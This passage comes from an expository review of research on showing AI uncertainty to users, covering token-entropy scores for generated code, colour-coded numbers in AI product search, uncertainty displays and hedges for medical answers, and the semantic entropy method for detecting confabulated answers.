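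A single wrong symbol can break a program, so the method averages only the five highest token entropies. Suppose one 100-token program has five tokens with an entropy of 1.2 and 95 with 0.02, while every token in another has an entropy of 0.08. The average over all tokens is about 0.08 for both programs, but the average of the top five is 1.2 for the first and 0.08 for the second. Only the top-five average therefore singles out the program with a few very uncertain tokens.

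For the second signal, the model writes ten plans in ordinary language for solving the problem, and the score measures how much they disagree. Comparing plans leaves out differences that exist only in the code, such as two ways of writing the same loop. For the third, the model writes ten tests, and the software counts how many the program fails.

Averaged over five models, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best method borrowed from ordinary text. Much of the gain may come from running the code. On one set of problems with one model, leaving out the tests cut the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.62, while leaving out either of the other signals lowered it by less than 0.01. The tests also provide a different kind of evidence from the other two signals, because a program can fail a test even when the model is confident. However, if the model misinterprets the task,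 its tests may contain the same mistake.

Entropy in comments was a misleading warning sign. For one model it had an AUROC of 0.375, meaning programs with more uncertain comments were more often correct. A display that colours comments along with code would draw attention to the wrong places, as the probability marks did in *Most Common Word*. The researchers did not test whether their scores help human reviewers, leaving that question for later work.

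An accurate score for a whole program doesn't show which lines are faulty. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes that separated right from wrong programs with an AUROC of up to 0.90. Picking out faulty lines from a mixture of right and wrong programs was much harder. But when the program was known to be wrong, the best probe ranked a faulty line among its top three in 81% of cases. Klassert suggests screening whole programs first and ranking lines only in the suspicious ones. Failing tests could also be used for screening, as they were by the programmers who used the edit model.

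An assistant could also act on its uncertainty without showing it. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, had small models rewrite a program whenever a probe rated it too uncertain. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of six set-ups, because rewrites often replaced correct programs with wrong ones. Rewriting until the program passed its tests raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points, but that gain was almost guaranteed because the study defined a correct program as one that passed its tests. The losses are more informative, because they show how many correct programs a weak signal can flag.

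### Highlights that come with alternatives

Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) built HiLDe, an assistant that addresses the complaint about unexplained marks. They had found that entropy alone marked too much, including variable names and debugging messages. It also missed choices that were unsafe for the task but common in the training data, such as a popular but weak method of protecting passwords, because a model can assign them high probability.

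HiLDe therefore has the main model continue the line from each alternative token, and a second model rates from 0 to 1 how much the change would matter. HiLDe lowers the entropy where the alternatives differ only in style and highlights the few tokens where a different choice would change how the program behaves. Clicking a highlighted token shows the alternative lines, each with a short explanation. If the programmer picks one, the model rewrites the rest of the code to fit.

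Eighteen programmers, mostly students, did two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model. The ordinary assistant could show up to five complete alternative answers, but without highlights or explanations. Programmers left an average of 2.67 security flaws with HiLDe and 3.89 without it (p = 0.01). With HiLDe, they spent about 76 seconds considering a suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36 with the ordinary assistant. Of the 42 flaws they fixed deliberately, 71% were in the tasks with HiLDe.

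These results are better than those Vasconcelos and colleagues got with probability marks, but the highlights may not be the reason, because HiLDe also supplied safer code and explained why it was safer. Every solution written with the ordinary assistant protected passwords badly, and according to its logs, the assistant never offered the stronger methods that HiLDe listed. The researchers also chose tasks on which the model tended to write unsafe code, so the experiment didn't measure how much time the highlights would waste on safe code.

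One flaw in the tasks let an attacker get out of a protected folder through a file that links elsewhere. Nobody fixed it with HiLDe, though one participant using the ordinary assistant did after reading outside documentation.

### What coding assistants show now

Highlighting doubtful tokens in code remains mostly a research idea. Gros and Devanbu write that developers currently receive only the code, and Rakasi and colleagues write that assistants typically deliver a completion whether the model's confidence in it is high or low. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes probability highlighting as a feature of commercial tools, but the example Vasconcelos and colleagues give is OpenAI's playground, which is not a coding assistant. *TokenScope* (Fard, 2026) presents a tool that displays uncertainty and alternatives for each token, mainly so that researchers can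 study where generated code goes wrong.

GitHub's *Copilot feature matrix* lists completions, chat and code review, but no display of uncertainty. In January 2026, GitHub added colours to Copilot's completions in the Visual Studio editor, but they distinguish variables from functions rather than marking uncertain tokens (GitHub, 2026).

Copilot predicts edits, and since an update that GitHub (2026) announced in July, it can propose follow-up changes anywhere in the open file. This resembles the edit model, except that the programmer sees a proposed change instead of a warning. The proposed change shows programmers how to edit the code, which the marks in the experiment did not, but it is also written by AI and may be wrong.

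Copilot's code review also uses disagreement without showing it. According to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, several AI reviewers examine the same code, and one method of combining their findings drops any that too few reviewers reported. This spares the programmer some false alarms, but it may also drop a real error that only one reviewer noticed.

Microsoft's design guidance page *Visual uncertainty highlighting* presents the edit model's marks as an example for other designers. It warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a product's users.

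Programmers now often review a whole *pull request*, a package of proposed changes, written by an AI agent. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier research had largely left open how reviewers decide whether to trust one. In a large package, a detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose the package has 1,000 lines, 20 of them faulty, and the detector flags 70% of the faulty lines and 30% of the others, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.77 allows. It would flag 308 lines, 14 of them faulty, and miss the other six faulty lines.

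## Colour-coding uncertain claims in an AI product search

A shopper who asks an AI tool which of two cars to buy has much less to check than a programmer reviewing a thousand lines of code. The answer may depend on a single number, which the shopper can look up. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested probability colours in this setting and found that they helped (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). In spring 2023 they ran two experiments, one comparing AI search with ordinary web search and one adding colours to the AI's answers.

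### One number that reverses the choice

Participants played the owner of a city delivery service choosing between two sport utility vehicles (SUVs). The right choice was the one with more cargo space for its length, which would carry more parcels and be easier to park. Cargo space meant the room behind the driver's seat with all the other seats folded down.

The AI tended to give the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded, which was the correct figure. Toyota's *2020 4Runner* lists 89.7 cubic feet with the seats folded and 47.2 with them up for most versions, and a length of 190.2 inches for several. The mistake therefore lowers the ratio of cargo space to length from 0.47 to 0.25.

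One of the researchers' example queries compares the 4Runner with the 2020 GMC Terrain. The Terrain has 63.3 cubic feet of cargo space and is 182.3 inches long, according to Autoblog's *2020 GMC Terrain SLE All-wheel Drive*, so its ratio of cargo space to length is 0.35. The 4Runner is the right choice, but the wrong cargo figure makes the Terrain look better.

### Faster, but often wrong when the AI was wrong

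For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 90 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They randomly gave each person either a search engine built on Bing or an AI tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences without links. Everyone did five tasks, and the first four were routine comparisons of popular SUVs, which the AI usually got right. The fifth task was the same for everyone and included the 4Runner.

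| Average result | Web search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 min | 1.6 min |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, routine tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, 4Runner task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

AI search halved the time without any detectable loss of accuracy on the routine tasks. On the 4Runner task, 24 of the 51 people with the AI tool got correct answers and chose the right vehicle, while the other 27 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong one. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked about the figure again, even though the stated cargo space was abnormally small for a large SUV, as the 2023 preprint *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* points out. Both groups rated their results about equally reliable.

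Among people who asked only once, most of those who got the wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who got the right answer had tended to use their own words. Asking again with different wording might therefore have exposed the error. Repeating the question verbatim would not have exposed it, because the researchers had set the temperature to 0, which made the tool always give the same reply to the same query.

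### Turning probabilities into colours

In the second experiment, 120 people did three tasks, all with an AI tool; there was no web search group. One group saw plain text, another saw doubtful measurements in red, and a third saw those in red and the other measurements in green. The researchers used the older GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 didn't provide token probabilities, so the accuracy figures from the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

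The software coloured only numerical measurements, such as cargo space, length and the ratio between them. A number was red if its token probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. Since a number like 47.2 spans several tokens, the software used only the probability of the part before the decimal point, "47". For numbers below 1, such as 0.248, it used the part after the point, presumably because the leading zero carries almost no information.

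If GPT-3 gave "47" a probability of 0.45 and "89" 0.40, then wrote "47", the number would be red. With a probability of 0.55, the same wrong number would be green, or uncoloured in the version that used only red. The ratio calculated from that number could also be green, because it would be consistent with the cargo space already stated.

The researchers also controlled when the AI was likely to be wrong. They put the true measurements into GPT-3's instructions for every query except the first one of the third task, which again involved a comparison the model tended to get wrong. On that query, GPT-3 had to rely on its training, and it often produced a wrong measurement to which it assigned a low probability. The instructions included the true measurements again for any follow-up questions.

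### More checking when the answer was wrong

| Average result | No colours | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, third task | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Queries per task, first two tasks | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Queries, third task | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rated reliability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Both kinds of colouring doubled accuracy on the third task, and these gains are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 for red only and p < 0.01 for red and green). On the first two tasks, where the AI was mostly right, accuracy was high and similar in all three groups. The colours therefore reduced overreliance, with no sign that people rejected more correct answers.

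Even with the colours, many people chose the wrong vehicle on the third task, and those groups did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The plain answers had led most people to the wrong vehicle, and the colours roughly cancelled out that effect.

Most of the improvement came from people asking follow-up questions. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants who first asked for the whole comparison at once. Without colours, 2 of 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question in the second task, when the answer was right, and 2 of 19 in the third, when it was wrong. With colours, 5 of 24 did so in the second task and 15 of 31 in the third.

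Without colours, the follow-up rate was 11% for both right and wrong answers, while with colours it was 21% for right answers and 48% for wrong ones. These subgroups are small, and how participants phrased their questions determined which subgroup they fell into, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the full groups.

The checking took time, and both groups with colours were slower than the plain-text group on the third task. On the first two tasks, the red-and-green group was also slightly slower, but the red-only group was not detectably slower. The groups with colours rated reliability and the overall experience slightly lower, though the differences could be due to chance. People who had seen colours were more likely to complain in their comments that the tool gave no sources.

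### Why the colours may have worked

Because assignment was random, we can conclude that the colours caused the improvement on the third task. The researchers varied only the colours, so we can't tell which features of the task made this improvement possible.

One likely reason is that the doubtful number was also the wrong one. The researchers picked a comparison for which this would usually be true, and supplied the correct figures elsewhere so that the model would state them with high probability. The experiment tests how people react to a well-placed cue, as the edit-model experiment did for code, although here the colours came from token probabilities. The researchers don't report how people reacted to wrong numbers in green, so we can't rule out that the colours made people worse at catching unmarked errors, as happened in dictation. Everyone also saw the same difficult comparison,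 so adding participants wouldn't show how often red would mark the errors in other product searches.

Colouring only numbers may have helped too. "47" and "89" can't be two wordings of the same measurement, so a low probability for a number is more likely to reflect doubt about the fact than a low probability for a word. This might explain why colours based on token probability worked here but had no detectable benefit for programmers. In a medical experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also found that marking tokens didn't help people detect errors, although it raised their agreement with the AI.

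The answers also contained few numbers, so users had little to look through. Spatharioti and colleagues never varied the length of the answers, so the advantage of short ones is a conjecture. In pilot tests, they found that schemes with more than two colours were less effective.

The tool also showed its working. According to the preprint, the researchers first left this out because they feared that too many numbers would confuse people, but then noticed that it helped people spot inconsistencies and learn what size of number to expect. All three groups saw the working, so it can't explain the difference between them. Without it, however, an answer might have named only the better vehicle and contained no measurements to colour.

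Participants also needed the number to make a choice. This was less true of the questions in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), which tested highlights with 4,927 American participants. They read search results about subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some saw AI answers with low-confidence passages in orange, and others also saw high-confidence passages in green. Both versions reduced trust, and people who saw highlights clicked less and spent less time on the results than people who saw plain AI answers.

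That is the opposite of what happened in the car search, where colours led to more checking, possibly because Li and Aral's participants only had to rate the information and so had little reason to investigate a doubtful passage. Li and Aral didn't measure whether people caught errors, so we can't tell from the lower trust in their experiment whether the highlights succeeded or failed.

### Having somewhere to check

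A participant who doubted a number could check it in seconds by asking the tool again. The second answer was likely to be right because the researchers had put the true figures into the instructions. Accuracy on the third task therefore largely measured whether people asked twice. In ordinary use, the model might repeat the wrong number when asked again, and the user might take the repetition as confirmation.

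Confidence scores may be of little use to people who can't check the AI's recommendations. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the scores affected which recommendations people accepted but didn't improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

But giving people a way to check answers is not enough either. In the first car experiment, people could have asked the AI tool again, yet nobody questioned a wrong figure. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that was wrong on three of six factual questions and let them consult any other source. Many still relied on wrong answers. Some always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the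 answer itself.

Yazan and colleagues' chatbot did not colour-code its claims. Together with the car search findings, their result suggests that a cue and a source may work best together, because the cue gives people a reason to use the source. Testing this would require an experiment that varied both, for example by giving only some participants accurate answers to their follow-up questions.

Having only two vehicles to choose from may also have made the colours more useful. Someone who distrusts a recommendation can pick the other vehicle, whereas a shopper with ten options would still have to choose among the other nine. The follow-up questions suggest that many people checked, but the published results don't show how many switched vehicles without checking.

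Spatharioti and colleagues also expect reactions to depend on what people are looking for. Someone who wants only a rough idea of the calories in a food might accept a number shown in red. Participants received no bonus for choosing correctly, so people spending their own money might check more carefully, with or without colours.

### From GPT-3 to tools that read the web

The findings about how people behave probably carry over better than those about token probabilities. There is no obvious reason why people would now be less inclined to accept a fluent answer, or less likely to notice a red number in a short one. But Spatharioti and colleagues warn that token probabilities need not match the chance of being right, and that training models on human preferences can make the match worse.

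In the second experiment, when the true measurements were in GPT-3's instructions, the model mostly repeated them with high probability, so they turned green. Many AI search tools now read web pages before they answer, and a wrong measurement copied from a page would presumably turn green too, because the colour would show only that the number fitted the text the model had just read. The 4Runner's seats-up figure might also turn green if the page listed it without explaining which seats were folded.

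A tool that can look up the 4Runner's specifications is less likely to make GPT-3's mistake, but product advice can be wrong even when every number in it is right. When the British consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT to recommend child car seats, its suggestions included a seat that Which? had issued a safety alert about after poor crash-test results. The seat's name and price can be correct and have high probabilities, so colouring the measurements in the answer wouldn't warn the buyer.

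Tools that read the web can show their sources, which the participants in the car search had wanted. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true, using only statements on which the AI's confidence was fairly low. Showing them the evidence the AI had gathered, together with search results but without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong. Links alone are a less dependable cue, since Li and Aral found that links raised trust in AI answers just as much when the links were broken or invented.

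## Word, step and whole-answer uncertainty on medical questions

Unlike the car comparisons, a medical question rarely has a single number as its answer. The answer may contain a dozen claims, any of which could be wrong, so a designer has to decide whether to show uncertainty about each word, each step of the argument or the whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang compared all three in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* and found that word marking raised agreement with the AI but didn't help people detect errors.

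### Four displays of the same answers

The participants were 192 Americans from Prolific, a website for paid research. None had a medical job and nearly all had a university degree. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved spironolactone for treating acne. The same questions appear in an earlier experiment on hedged wording, *I'm Not Sure, But* by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024).

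GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had written the answers in advance, with a list of linked sources under each. It was right on four questions and wrong on four. Before choosing yes or no, participants could open the links or search Google in a panel on the same page. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four displays, with 48 people per display:

- *No cue*: the plain answer.
- *Words*: a heat map with a darker red background behind more uncertain words. Participants could point at a word to see its exact score, and could set a threshold below which the colour disappeared.
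- *Steps*: a diagram that linked the AI's main claim to the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for the claim and for each argument.
- *Whole answer*: a red bar with one percentage, such as "Uncertainty: 87.0%".

### From token probabilities to word scores

Models often split a word into several tokens, so the researchers combined each word's token probabilities into one score. They averaged the log probabilities of the word's tokens, raised *e* to that average to get a probability, and subtracted that from 1.

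For example, a model might write the word "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The log probabilities are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, which average −0.34. Raising *e* to −0.34 gives 0.71, so the display would show an uncertainty of 0.29. The middle part alone would have an uncertainty of 0.5, but averaging it with two likelier parts hides much of that doubt.

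The result also differs from the probability of the word, which is the product of the three probabilities, 0.36, and would give an uncertainty of 0.64. Pimentel and Meister (2024) point out in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that even the product needs a correction for GPT-style models. These models mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the product for "certain" also counts texts in which the word turns out to be "certainly" or "certainty".

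Multiplying the probabilities of a word's parts would turn many long words red just because they have more parts. A drug name with five parts, each with a probability of 0.9, has a product of only 0.59. Averaging avoids this, but it has a worse drawback in medical text, where the first part of a drug's name often determines the rest. If the model gives the first part a probability of 0.3 and each of the next three 0.99, the averaged uncertainty is 0.27. A one-token word with a probability of 0.3 would get 0.7. The model is about equally unsure of both words, but with a threshold of 50%, only the short one would be red.

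### Granularity and signal changed together

Only the word display used token probabilities. For the other two, the researchers asked the model to state its uncertainty as a percentage, for the whole answer or for each argument. They adjusted the scores in the diagram with a method from earlier work. A difference between two groups could therefore come from the size of the marked text, the source of the scores or the look of the display.

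Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used more than one method across the three granularities. They argue that each granularity has its own usual method, and that imposing one on all three would have made some of the displays unrealistically poor. In pilot tests, people also found stated scores for reasoning steps easier to interpret. To keep the displays comparable, the researchers viewed them side by side and discussed any answer that seemed much more doubtful in one than in another.

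The experiment is therefore a reasonable comparison of three displays that a developer might build, but it is weak evidence about the effect of granularity alone. A cleaner test would average token probabilities over each word, each step and the whole answer, and show all the scores in the same colours.

### More agreement, but no better judgment

| Display | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Discrimination | Participants' accuracy |
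|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |
| Steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |

The discrimination column is calculated from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper. With word marking, people accepted 5.9 percentage points more of the right answers and 5.6 more of the wrong ones. They trusted the answers more overall, which is the opposite of what a blanket warning does, and were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

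Overall agreement rose from 67.4% to 73.0%, a barely statistically significant difference. But the researchers compared three displays with plain text on about ten outcomes, so chance alone would produce one or two such differences.

The paper's main table gives averages of 82.0% and 47.2% without a cue, and 88.1% and 58.3% with word marking, which differ slightly from those in its text. By the table's averages, discrimination fell from 34.8 to 29.8 points. Discrimination can also be calculated from the accuracy column. Half the AI's answers were wrong and every question had only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer always produced the right one. Accuracy should therefore equal 50% plus half the discrimination, and the reported accuracy implies discrimination of 31.4 points without a cue and 29.6 with word marking. The estimated change in discrimination is thus a gain of 0.3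 points using the text's averages, a loss of 5.0 using the table's, and a loss of 1.8 using the accuracy column.

All of these changes could be due to chance. Each group gave 192 judgments of right answers and 192 of wrong ones. If we treat the judgments as independent, the margin of error on a difference in discrimination between two groups is about 12 points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit or harm from word marking. The drop of about 10 points with whole-answer scores also falls within that margin, and the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the displays.

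### Less checking with the diagram

The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking the most. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw plain answers, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They were also more likely to say they had based their decision on the AI's answer. Neither the word marks nor the whole-answer scores had a clear effect on clicks or searches.

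Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram substituted for outside checking because people could inspect the arguments and their scores without leaving the page. One participant said they did not check because the tool had already summarized all the key information. This is worrying because the same model produced the answer, the arguments and the scores.

But people who saw the diagram targeted their searches better, searching on 33.9% of the questions the AI had answered wrongly and 15.7% of those it had answered correctly. There was no significant difference of this kind with plain answers or word marks. People with the diagram still accepted 51.9% of wrong answers, almost exactly the same share as people with no cue. At best, they reached the same accuracy with fewer searches, but they didn't finish measurably faster.

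The displays also affected people's confidence in their own final answers. On a five-point scale, it averaged 4.25 without a cue, 4.16 with word marks, 4.09 with a whole-answer score and 3.96 with the diagram. Confidence was significantly lower with the score and the diagram than without a cue. Since people were wrong about a third of the time in every group, a little less confidence was probably justified. Someone who feels unsure might ask a doctor before acting on the answer, but the experiment couldn't test this because participants had to answer yes or no.

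It is less clear whether the displays changed confidence in the AI. The main analysis found no significant differences, though average confidence was lowest with the diagram. In a later analysis in the same paper, confidence was highest with the diagram and lowest with plain answers.

### Why the cues may have failed

The researchers think that word marks provide "local reassurance". A reader who sees a few red words in a long answer may treat the rest as approved, much as people in the dictation experiment seem to have done with words that weren't underlined. This would explain why agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. The explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't record which words people relied on, and participants with different thresholds would have seen different marks.

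The wrong answers also had few obvious words to highlight. GPT-4o mini began its answer about acne by falsely stating that spironolactone is an FDA-approved treatment. It then mentioned "this approval", a "formal approval by regulatory authorities" and a "regulatory endorsement". These phrases fit the earlier error, so the model could easily have given them high probabilities. A reader would then see the error stated four times, mostly in uncoloured words.

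The sources listed under the answer included a good error cue that didn't come from the model's uncertainty. One source was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and "off-label" means that the regulator hasn't approved that use. Some participants also became suspicious when links were broken or irrelevant.

Another explanation in the paper is that models' uncertainty scores are often overconfident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites general evidence for this from Harsha and colleagues, in whose work models stated an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. But this explanation doesn't fit the whole-answer scores that participants saw. The stated uncertainty was 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. If we pair each of these right answers with each wrong one, the wrong answer has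 the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 pairs.

People made little use of this information. If an AI answers no to a yes-or-no question with an uncertainty of 87%, the answer is probably yes by its own estimate. Someone who did no research and just reversed the AI's answer whenever the uncertainty was above 50% would have answered five of these seven questions correctly, or 71%. The participants who saw whole-answer scores averaged 61.7% over all eight questions. Seven questions are far too few to establish how good such scores are, but people here seem to have gotten less out of them than they could have. Some participants complained that they didn't know where the percentages came from. Others noticed that the stated certainty didn't always match the quality of an answer, and stopped relying on it.

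Villavicencio and colleagues also point to the difficulty of the questions. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and being very confident, but got half the answers wrong. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that difficulty is only part of the explanation. In their experiment, 114 people answered the same eight questions without AI, mostly by searching the web, and got 74.2% right. On the four questions that the AI got wrong, they got about 65% right. In Villavicencio and colleagues' newer experiment, people shown plain AI answers got 48% of those four right. The two experiments had different participants and took place years apart, but laypeople with a search engine could evidently answer many of the questions correctly.

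Finally, participants may already have been wary of AI answers. Many said they routinely checked them, including some who saw no cue. Without a cue, participants accepted 52% of the wrong answers, compared with 67% in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, so there was less overreliance for a display to reduce. Growing public scepticism may explain this gap, but the AI answers also differed between the two experiments.

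### Saying "I'm not sure" instead

Kim and colleagues tested hedges in words, rather than colours or percentages. In September 2023, they gave 290 people answers to the eight questions written by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, an AI search tool. Four answers were right and four wrong, as in the later experiment. One group saw the answers unchanged. A second group saw half of them begin with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". A third saw half begin with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Another 114 people had no AI, bringing the total to 404 participants.

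The first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by smaller amounts that chance could explain.

This is surprising because the researchers had placed the hedges at random. A hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so it gave no information about which answers to doubt. A breakdown by right and wrong answers shows how it could still help. The discrimination figures are again calculated from the published averages.

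| Answers | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

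In the first-person group, a hedge cut acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and acceptance of right answers by only 3.0, probably because it prompted people to look things up. They reported using their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. A search tends to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one, so the hedge could help people without showing them where the error was.

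This group also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge than people who never saw hedges (56.4% vs. 67.0%). If they had taken a missing hedge as a sign that an answer was safe, they should have accepted more. The impersonal hedges had no such effect on unhedged answers. Kim and colleagues describe this breakdown as exploratory, so the smaller differences in the table may not appear in another experiment.

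Random hedges helped people, while the whole-answer scores didn't, even though the scores ranked the AI's answers well. This may not be because words work better than percentages, since the two displays also differed in other ways. The hedge came at the very start of the answer, where it was hard to miss, and it stood out because it appeared on only half the answers. It also replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", so people had to read on to find the AI's verdict. No experiment has yet compared the two displays with the same participants and the same answers.

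People who saw the first-person hedges were also less willing to rely on the system in future. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges. A company might hesitate to add hedges that make its product less appealing, even if they make users more accurate.

The benefit also depended on how often the AI was wrong. In the experiment, half of the hedged answers contained an error, so checking them was worthwhile. If an AI is right 95% of the time and its hedges are placed at random, people who check hedged answers would find 19 out of 20 correct, and they would probably soon learn to ignore the hedges.

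## Semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement in meaning

Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mostly on wrong answers instead of at random, but this requires a signal that separates wrong answers from right ones. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely resampled answers spread over different meanings, is a standard candidate. Researchers still test new methods against it, as in *LProp* (2026), a paper on AI agents.

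*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised it and tested it more widely. Both papers came from the University of Oxford. The second is about *confabulations*, its term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they can change when the tokens are sampled again. Asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, given identical instructions.

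### From ten answers to one number

The software asks the model the question ten times at a temperature of 1. It also asks once at a temperature of 0.1 and treats the result as the model's best answer, which the researchers then mark right or wrong. The software calculates the score from the ten answers alone, so the score describes how the model responds to the question and doesn't take into account the answer a user would read.

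Next, the software groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. For a question about France's capital, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together. A second language model, either a small one trained for the task or a general one such as GPT-3.5, checks whether one answer implies another. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the small model correctly identified whether answers had the same meaning in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

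The test has to work in both directions because a vague answer follows from many precise ones. "It launched in 1998" follows from both "It launched on 1 October 1998" and "It launched on 3 March 1998", which contradict each other. A one-way test could put all three in the same group.

The strict test also causes false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software counted these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer. The software can also group answers that differ in meaning. When the question was whether encephalitis inflames the brain or the central nervous system, it once grouped the two answers together, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the research group behind the method.

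Finally, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, which gives a probability for each meaning, and computes the entropy of those totals. If there are *k* meanings with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the semantic entropy is:

SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 whether it is calculated over wordings or meanings. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because the first two answers have the same meaning and a combined probability of 0.9.

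Multiplying token probabilities would penalise long answers, so Farquhar and colleagues use the average log probability per token, then rescale the groups' totals to add up to 1. They admit that this averaging has little theoretical justification, although it has worked in practice. They also now give more likely meanings more weight when estimating the entropy from a limited number of answers. OATML reports that this change gave much better results, and that bugs had made the 2023 results worse than they should have been.

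### Counting answers instead

For chatbots that don't provide token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues offer a *discrete* version, which estimates the probability of each meaning as the share of sampled answers with that meaning. It performed about as well as the full version in their tests.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times in ten different wordings. Six answers mean one thing, three mean another and one means a third. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is:

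−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Counting wordings instead would give ten shares of 0.1 each and an entropy of 2.30.

| Meanings of ten differently worded answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten the same | 2.30 | 0 |
| Five and five | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Six, three and one | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| All ten different | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Entropy over wordings is the same in every row, so it can't distinguish a model whose answers all mean the same thing from one that makes up a new answer each time.

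The score doesn't show which meaning is right. In the third row it is 0.90 whether the correct meaning is the one given by six answers, by three or by one. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model always gives the same answer. If a model departs from its usual answer one time in ten, all ten answers will agree about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), and five answers will agree about 59% of the time.

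The sampling temperature also affects the results. At a low temperature the model may repeat its most likely answer, so the alternatives don't appear, while at a high temperature it makes more mistakes. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar got their best results at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference.

### How well the score sorts answers

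The 2023 experiments used OPT, a family of openly available models, with up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On trivia questions, the largest model's ten answers to a question had 1.9 distinct meanings on average when it was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on these questions, compared with 0.79 for counting the distinct meanings. On questions about a passage supplied to the model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.66.

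Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. The sets covered trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google queries and elementary-school maths problems, with 400 test questions from each. The models answered in full sentences, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched a reference. The researchers compared semantic entropy with three other methods:

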